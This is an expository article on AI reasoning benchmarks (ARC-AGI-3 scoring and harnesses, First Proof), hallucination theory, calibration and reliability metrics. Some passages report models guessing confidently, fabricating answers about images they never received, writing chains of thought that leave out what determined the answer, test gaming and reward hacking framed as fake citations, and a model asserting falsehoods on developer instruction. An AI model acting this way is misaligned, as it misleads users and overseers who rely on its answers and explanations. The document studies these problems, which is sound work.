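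Chen's system is a contest entry that runs offline, so its score doesn't show how well ChatGPT or Claude would do. A good score also doesn't require broad knowledge. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the small models described earlier. Its makers trained it from scratch, and it got 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

The secret puzzles may not be entirely new to the models, either. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on millions of the results. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Its reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the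 test uses. Gemini's training data evidently included ARC puzzles, though this doesn't show how much they helped. The data probably also included close variants of the secret puzzles, even if the exact puzzles were new to the model.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures.

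Anyone can play 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). The other 110 games are secret, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of these, called the semi-private set, and keeps the remaining 55 for its contest.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level on their first attempt. It doesn't mean that a typical person can complete every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of 14 completed another.

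### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with people playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If *h*<sub>l</sub> is the human baseline for level *l* and *a*<sub>l</sub> is the number of actions the model took to complete it, the level score is

*S*<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, (*h*<sub>l</sub>/*a*<sub>l</sub>)<sup>2</sup>)

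The baseline is roughly the median player who completed the level, meaning the third-best of four or five. The model scores zero on any level it doesn't complete. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* puts the 1.15 inside the square, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation give 1.15 as the highest possible level score.

Later levels count for more. If a game has *n* levels and the model completes the first *k*, its score for the game is

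*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*<sub>1</sub> + 2·*S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*·*S*<sub>n</sub>)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

The final score is the average of *E* over all the games.

Suppose a model completes four levels of a six-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Level number × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 2.30 |
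| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 30 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 30 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.30 and the level numbers add up to 21, so the model scores 4.30/21, or 20.5%. If it had beaten the baseline easily on all four levels, the first part of the formula would have limited its score to 10/21, or 47.6%.

Because the scoring squares efficiency, a model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. A model with a middling score may therefore have had considerable success, but a score of 0.5% indicates little, since completing just the first level of every six-level game at the human pace would earn 4.8%.

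### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

The best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In April the foundation made the human baseline slightly easier to match, which it estimated added only about half a percentage point to scores. Later in July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

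| Date (2026) | Model | ARC Prize's standard test | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

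The two columns of scores come from tests with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use.

OpenAI began to look into the harness because its July result made little sense. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but made little progress in simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness deleted the model's private chain of thought after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most.

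OpenAI then turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

The foundation now reports results for both kinds of harness. Its standard harness carries forward any notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

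### Did the harness reveal the ability or supply it?

Arguably, the adapter only removed an obstacle that the test itself had created. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and kept only brief notes, would also play badly. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts a company's general settings if it did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers can use them. He objects to harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format.

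GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort also support this reading. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at all of these levels. We would expect this if Astra spent much of its effort in the standard test re-deriving conclusions it had already reached. It needed less effort per move once it could retain them.

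But memory is also part of learning a game. In the standard test, a model has to select what to write down, and Claude Fable 5.2 evidently did this better than GPT-6.2 Astra, or depended less on the reasoning it lost. With the adapter, the company's software does some of that work. Someone who wants to compare the models without their makers' software has good reason to prefer the standard score.

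Some harnesses supply much more than memory. A team at Duke University built one around Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another public game, but the score stayed at 0% on yet another game. The foundation concluded that scores with such a harness mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who built it.

Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness has a model write the rules of the game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues could see the public games, and they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The harness provided a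 method for finding each game's rules and a computer that applied them without error, but not the rules themselves. GPT-4 had needed the same kind of help with the invented language described earlier.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was apparently doing something similar without such a harness. The foundation saw it write a game's mechanics as logical rules and invent its own shorthand to track what was happening. Models can therefore come to do work that once needed a harness, as happened with chain of thought.

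The adapter seems to have let Astra use an ability it already had. It contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them, and it worked on games that OpenAI's engineers weren't supposed to have seen. The 99.9% score is a fair measure of Astra's ability to learn an unfamiliar game of this kind when it has access to its earlier reasoning, but 62.7% is a better guide to what to expect from software that discards that reasoning.

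Either score could reflect special preparation. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation tries to discount such training but can't inspect what a company has done. The semi-private games also pass through the companies' servers during testing, which the foundation considers a small risk.

### Theorems nobody had proved

Research problems with no published solution give better protection against memorised answers. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, uses such problems to test how useful AI is for research. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, describes its second round, from June 2026. The organisers collected ten problems from mathematicians in many fields and accepted only publicly available models. Paid experts spent two days at Harvard marking the answers. They passed a proof if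 a journal would accept it with no more than minor revisions.

ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right. The best entry, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got six or seven. It used the same model, which could call on others, including Claude and Gemini, when it was stuck. (The scores are ranges because some proofs were borderline.) With only ten problems, a difference of two could be luck, but software that checks a model's work and prompts it to keep trying seems to matter here too. According to Howlett, a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends either to respond that it is too hard or to make up a solution.

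Companies' unreleased models had already gone further. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. It concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points with a spacing of one unit has 180 such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only very slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*<sup>1.01</sup> or any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements in which the number grows at least as fast as *n* raised to some fixed power above 1. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

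In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. In November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

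### Do models only retrieve?

These results show that models can do more than find stored answers. The training data contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis or refutation of Erdős's conjecture, because neither existed.

A weaker claim is that models find known methods and combine them. Howlett's account of First Proof partly supports this. The models were especially good at finding obscure references and at persistently trying familiar techniques on new problems. In one case, the model carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious. This is still reasoning about a new problem, and people do a good deal of mathematics the same way.

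The foundation defended a more careful version of the claim in January 2026, when *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the reasoning of leading models as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". *ARC-AGI-3* adds that models do well where they know enough about a subject and where their answers can be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning is not limited in this way by knowledge of a subject.

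The contrast between models and people is overstated. How well people reason also depends on the subject, as with the Wason cards and the compass problems, and mathematicians need years of study before they can prove anything new in their field.

The claim about models is harder to assess from theorems alone. Mathematics meets both of the foundation's conditions, since it has an enormous literature and its proofs can be checked, so we would expect models to prove new theorems if the claim were true. The secret games are a better test because there is so little to know about them in advance. Unless OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on many similar games, its score on them is hard to reconcile with the view that models can reason only about subjects they already know well. The foundation now calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it doesn't regard the model as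 generally intelligent.

### Solving a problem once and solving problems reliably

A model can solve some new problems and still fail on most of the ones it tries. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, which is a remarkable addition to mathematics but only about 9% of the total.

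Two measures make the difference precise. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is called pass@k, and the chance that all *k* are right is called pass^k. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving a problem each time, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model's chance *p* of solving a problem on one attempt is 10%, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 1% chance of solving it on both of two attempts.

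The 9% can't simply be used as *p* in these formulas, because it is a share of different problems, each tried once, rather than of repeated attempts at one problem. The model might solve those 372 problems every time and never solve any of the others, in which case more attempts would add nothing. Or it might have a small chance with each problem, and then more attempts would produce many more theorems. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from one try per problem.

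For mathematics, pass@k is often the relevant measure, because a theorem needs only one correct proof, but somebody still has to find that proof among the failures. Howlett reports that the First Proof models also produced large amounts of worthless text, and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls marking their answers painful and thankless. A program that checks formal proofs can do much of this work. A person who asks a model a question once and can't check the reply depends on *p* itself.

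The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, but that isn't an error rate either, because it counts only manuscripts in which OpenAI had found a serious mistake within a day.

### Closed problems and open ones

All these problems had a definite question and a way to check the answer. The sociologist of science Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that success on such problems won't carry over to science at its frontier. New theorems aren't evidence against his argument, because he accepts that computers can make new discoveries in a closed domain, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including discoveries that people lack the endurance to make.

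Collins's example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that people credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate data from noise in raw observations to find them. Collins argues that researchers in frontier science have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result, and that they often need new language to do it. He thinks this ability belongs to communities of people working together, and that a language model imitates a community's language without being a member of it.

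He is right that the successes so far leave this work out. People chose the ten First Proof problems, and Erdős posed the unit distance problem. The foundation similarly notes that its own games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world.

But BACON's limits are poor evidence about the models of 2026, and the boundary between closed and open problems isn't sharp enough to support the argument. In ARC-AGI-3, the player receives only a grid of colours and has to decide which cells form an object, which changes matter and what the goal might be. This is a small version of deciding what counts as data. GPT-6 Astra did it very well, although the designers had built a right answer into the game.

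Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. The test will be hard to design because it needs an agreed way to mark answers, and researchers haven't yet agreed on one in the kind of science Collins describes.

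## Why do models state wrong conclusions with confidence?

Models often state wrong answers as firmly as right ones, so someone who can't check an answer can seldom tell from its wording how likely it is to be right. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers understand fairly well why the first stage of training leads to hallucinations, but they disagree about why later training hasn't removed them.

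### An invented premise and an invalid step

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Suppose a model reasons that Kalai's birthday is on 3 July, the first of those dates, and that July is in the summer, so his birthday is in the summer. The argument is valid, but the model made up the date. Now suppose it reasons that Kalai's birthday is in the autumn and October is in the autumn, so his birthday is in October. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because his birthday could be in November.

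The two arguments look equally tidy to a reader who doesn't know the date. Looking up the date exposes the invented premise but may not expose the invalid step, since his birthday could happen to be in October. The model's chain of thought may not help either, because it can leave out what determined the answer.

Both faults count as hallucinations under the broad definition. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the narrower term "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them. Such answers tend to change between attempts, as the answers about Kalai's birthday did.

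A model can also go wrong when it has all the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes counting letters harder.

### Why predicting text leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text will make false statements even if every statement in its training text is true. Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them.

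Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. Its verdict counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong verdicts) − |V|/|E| − δ

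Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions of the text.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the verdict on every date is "invalid". That verdict is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the rate of wrong verdicts is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. We would expect this, since a date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365.

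A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text badly and have a large δ, because people who write about birthdays usually state them. Unlike birthdays, spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so models seldom misspell words.

The more rare facts there are, the more often a model will encounter facts it can't know. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements in that data are about people whose birthday is stated only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

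The estimate uses Alan Turing's method for judging how much is missing from a sample. If many birthdays appear only once in a very large collection of text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess those. It can therefore make these errors even if it remembers every birthday it saw once. Country capitals appear over and over, so models rarely get them wrong.

The 20% figure is a simplification. The full theorem subtracts δ and some corrections for chance, which come to about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and 2 points for 100 million. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it didn't allow for questions or the answer "I don't know".

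### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it doesn't do this enough because developers choose and tune models by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing false claims.

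They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and making a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, answering is worth on average

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is zero when *c* equals *t*, so answering improves the model's score on average only when its confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

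| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at 60% confidence | Value at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The same researchers tested this in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a note that only right answers would earn credit. The last column shows what each result would score if 1 point were deducted for each wrong answer.

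| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, only right answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A company that looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it presents guesses as facts.

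Removing the incentive to guess isn't enough by itself. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions that stated how answers would be scored. When the scoring was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't act on the stated penalty.

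Simple safeguards can help, such as having the model answer twice and decline if its answers disagree. This safeguard lowered GPT-5's ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a company from using it. But when the question stated a scoring rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score per question from 0.18 to 0.30.

Human ratings, like tests, probably push models toward confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers often train models on these ratings, and that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

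### Is the design of the models to blame?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute confident wrong answers to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rather than to incentives. They argue that a transformer always has to continue the text and cannot detect that it lacks the relevant facts, so it fills the gap with something plausible. In their view, rewards might make it say "I don't know" more often, but couldn't teach it when to say so. They report that an external fact-checker, which they call a Licensing Oracle, prevented every false answer in their experiments.

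Rewards can't supply missing facts, but a model can also continue a text with "I don't know", and the SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini used that response sensibly. With the ordinary prompt, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When the new prompt pushed it to answer nearly everything, it answered about 62% more of the questions but got only about 6% more of them right. If its other answers stayed about as good, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

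Models also differ too much for their shared design to be the whole explanation. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5-nano recognised 99.5% of the names as unknown, while Llama 3.2 3B recognised 8%. Even 99.5% isn't perfect, and a guarantee may well require an external check, but Ackermann and Emanuilov's experiments don't rule out other ways to greatly reduce the problem.

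The incentive account also has weaknesses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. The theorem about rare facts doesn't explain invented references either, though they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear several times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less reliably than a database does.

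Popular tests put pressure on developers to build models that guess, but developers can resist it if they accept lower scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer, while most of those tests still gave no credit for declining.

There is better evidence that rewards during training matter. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, so this reward may help with faulty reasoning as well as missing facts.

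### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, researchers can ask for a percentage or look at the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. They then group the answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right, as in this invented example:

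| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 14 points |
| 95% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 20 points |

This model is well calibrated at low confidence but overconfident when its stated confidence is near certainty. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For this model, it is (100 × 2 + 100 × 14 + 200 × 20)/400, or 14 points.

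A model can be well calibrated and still hallucinate. The imaginary model that gave every birthday a probability of 1/365 was perfectly calibrated, since each date had a 1 in 365 chance of being right. But the software picks one date at random and prints only that date, such as "3 July". The reader can't tell that its probability was low unless the model has been trained to express doubt in words.

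Base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, are often fairly well calibrated. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the probabilities the base model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was clearly worse.

Later models did badly on harder questions. By mid-2025, every model on the leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had answered fewer than 30% of them correctly. Most had calibration errors above 70%, because they gave high confidence ratings to answers that were usually wrong.

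Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly and reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, but its answers are useless.

### How often do current models hallucinate?

Published rates run from under 1% to over 90%, largely because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists these rates from June 2026:

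| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% means that, of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 86% wrongly and declined the rest. According to Live in the Future, it got 57% of all the questions right, the highest accuracy any model had reached on the test by then. It was therefore wrong on about 37% of all the questions and declined about 6%. The test's main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index score of zero.

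GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than any earlier model tested, but it seldom responded "I don't know" when it lacked the answer. A smaller model may sometimes identify the limits of its knowledge more easily. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline to answer, while one with a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly.

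Companies also report hallucination rates in the system cards they publish with new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions without web search and was unsure about 12.9%. It therefore got about 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

Newer versions don't always improve on this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also reported that when a developer instructed Mythos 5.1 to assert something false, it complied more often than recent Claude models if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. A model can therefore state a falsehood without being mistaken about the facts.

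Error rates are much lower for everyday requests. Aigazine, citing OpenAI's system card, gives results for thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. However, a response usually contains many claims, and 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses had at least one major error.

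*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports a much higher figure for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra. In OpenAI's internal tests, its factual error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, down from 53.6%. These tests differed from those used for GPT-5.2, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Terra is less reliable.

### Has training for reasoning helped?

Training for reasoning clearly helps when a model can work out the answer. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" correctly by spelling out the word and checking each letter. But a model can't work out a person's birthday that was never in its training data, however long it reasons. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers also gives a model no reward for declining when it can't find the answer.

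OpenAI's reasoning models of early 2025 often gave false answers. OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and declined only 1%. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) cites an OpenAI test of the larger o3 in which researchers deleted the images that the questions were about. o3 still answered 86.7% of the time, as if it could see them.

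GPT-5-thinking-mini, another reasoning model that OpenAI released a few months later, answered only 26% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. Its accuracy was 22%, slightly below o4-mini's 24%, so the improvement came from declining more questions. Training for reasoning evidently doesn't have to produce a high rate of false answers.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons before answering. But GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience show that a later, more capable model can still guess most of the time when it lacks the answer.

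Web search can supply some of the missing facts. Blake cites a study in which search combined with extended reasoning lowered the hallucination rate to 8.6%, though this figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards guessing.

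## When can a model's inference be trusted?

A model's tone is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right. People can instead look at the model's record on similar problems or check the answer itself. But a record can be misleading if it counts only one attempt at each problem, and so can a check that is prone to the same mistakes as the model.

### Right once and right every time

Most test scores give the share of questions that a model gets right on one attempt. Someone who uses a model for the same kind of task every day may care more about pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts are right. If a model has a 97% chance of success each time and its errors are independent, its pass^4 is 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 88.5%. Its pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four attempts, is above 99.99%.

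In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, some with pictures. One picture shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model passes a family only if it gets all 16 answers right, four on each prompt.

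The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once in four attempts. By the stricter measure, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% and the weakest model 18.6%.

The average of 85.8% is close to the 88.5% calculated above only by coincidence, because passing a family requires 16 right answers instead of four. Astra got 97.8% of prompts right on a single attempt. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It passed many more than that, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families.

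Other tests have found similar clusters. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues studied models that score almost perfectly on school mathematics. When the researchers varied the numbers in some of the problems, models such as gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed systematically, not at random. Knowing which problems a model gets wrong is therefore more useful than knowing its average score.

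The exam doesn't measure the error rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that models always get right. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the top models' scores, and gives no human score for 16 answers in a row.

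The exam also measures visual perception more than inference. Perceptual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A model that miscounts objects can still reason correctly from the wrong number. Extra reasoning helped much less with perceptual errors than with errors on text and symbols.

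The researchers originally planned a category for structural analogies ("A is to B as C is to D"), but the finished exam has no such questions. Questions had to be easy for people and hard for at least one model, so the category could be empty because people found its questions too difficult rather than because models have mastered analogies.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

People who can't check an answer often judge it by its explanation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's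 internal confidence.

In Anthropic's experiments with hints, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. A long explanation is still useful to a reader who checks each step, as one can with the argument about Rex the wumpus. But checking takes time and some knowledge of the subject, and people often ask a model because they lack one or the other.

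### Asking the same question again

A simple check is to ask the question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's attempts are independent:

| Chance of being right on one attempt | Chance that most of five attempts are right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting over several attempts improves accuracy when the model is usually right but lowers it when the model is usually wrong. It works well against calculation slips because these tend to differ between attempts. Comparing attempts also exposes some invented facts, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person. GPT-5's safeguard of answering twice relied on the same idea.

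Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model treats an altered riddle as the original, it may give the same wrong answer on all five attempts, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Some of the clustered errors in Google DeepMind's exam and in the school mathematics problems are of this kind, so the table's estimates for them are too optimistic.

Rewording the question can catch some errors that repetition misses. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) points out that models are highly sensitive to phrasing, yet standard tests usually report results for a single phrasing. It proposes sampling many versions of a prompt with the same meaning and provides a method for estimating how many are needed for a meaningful result. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) similarly criticizes published scores for often representing a model's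 best performance under carefully chosen settings.

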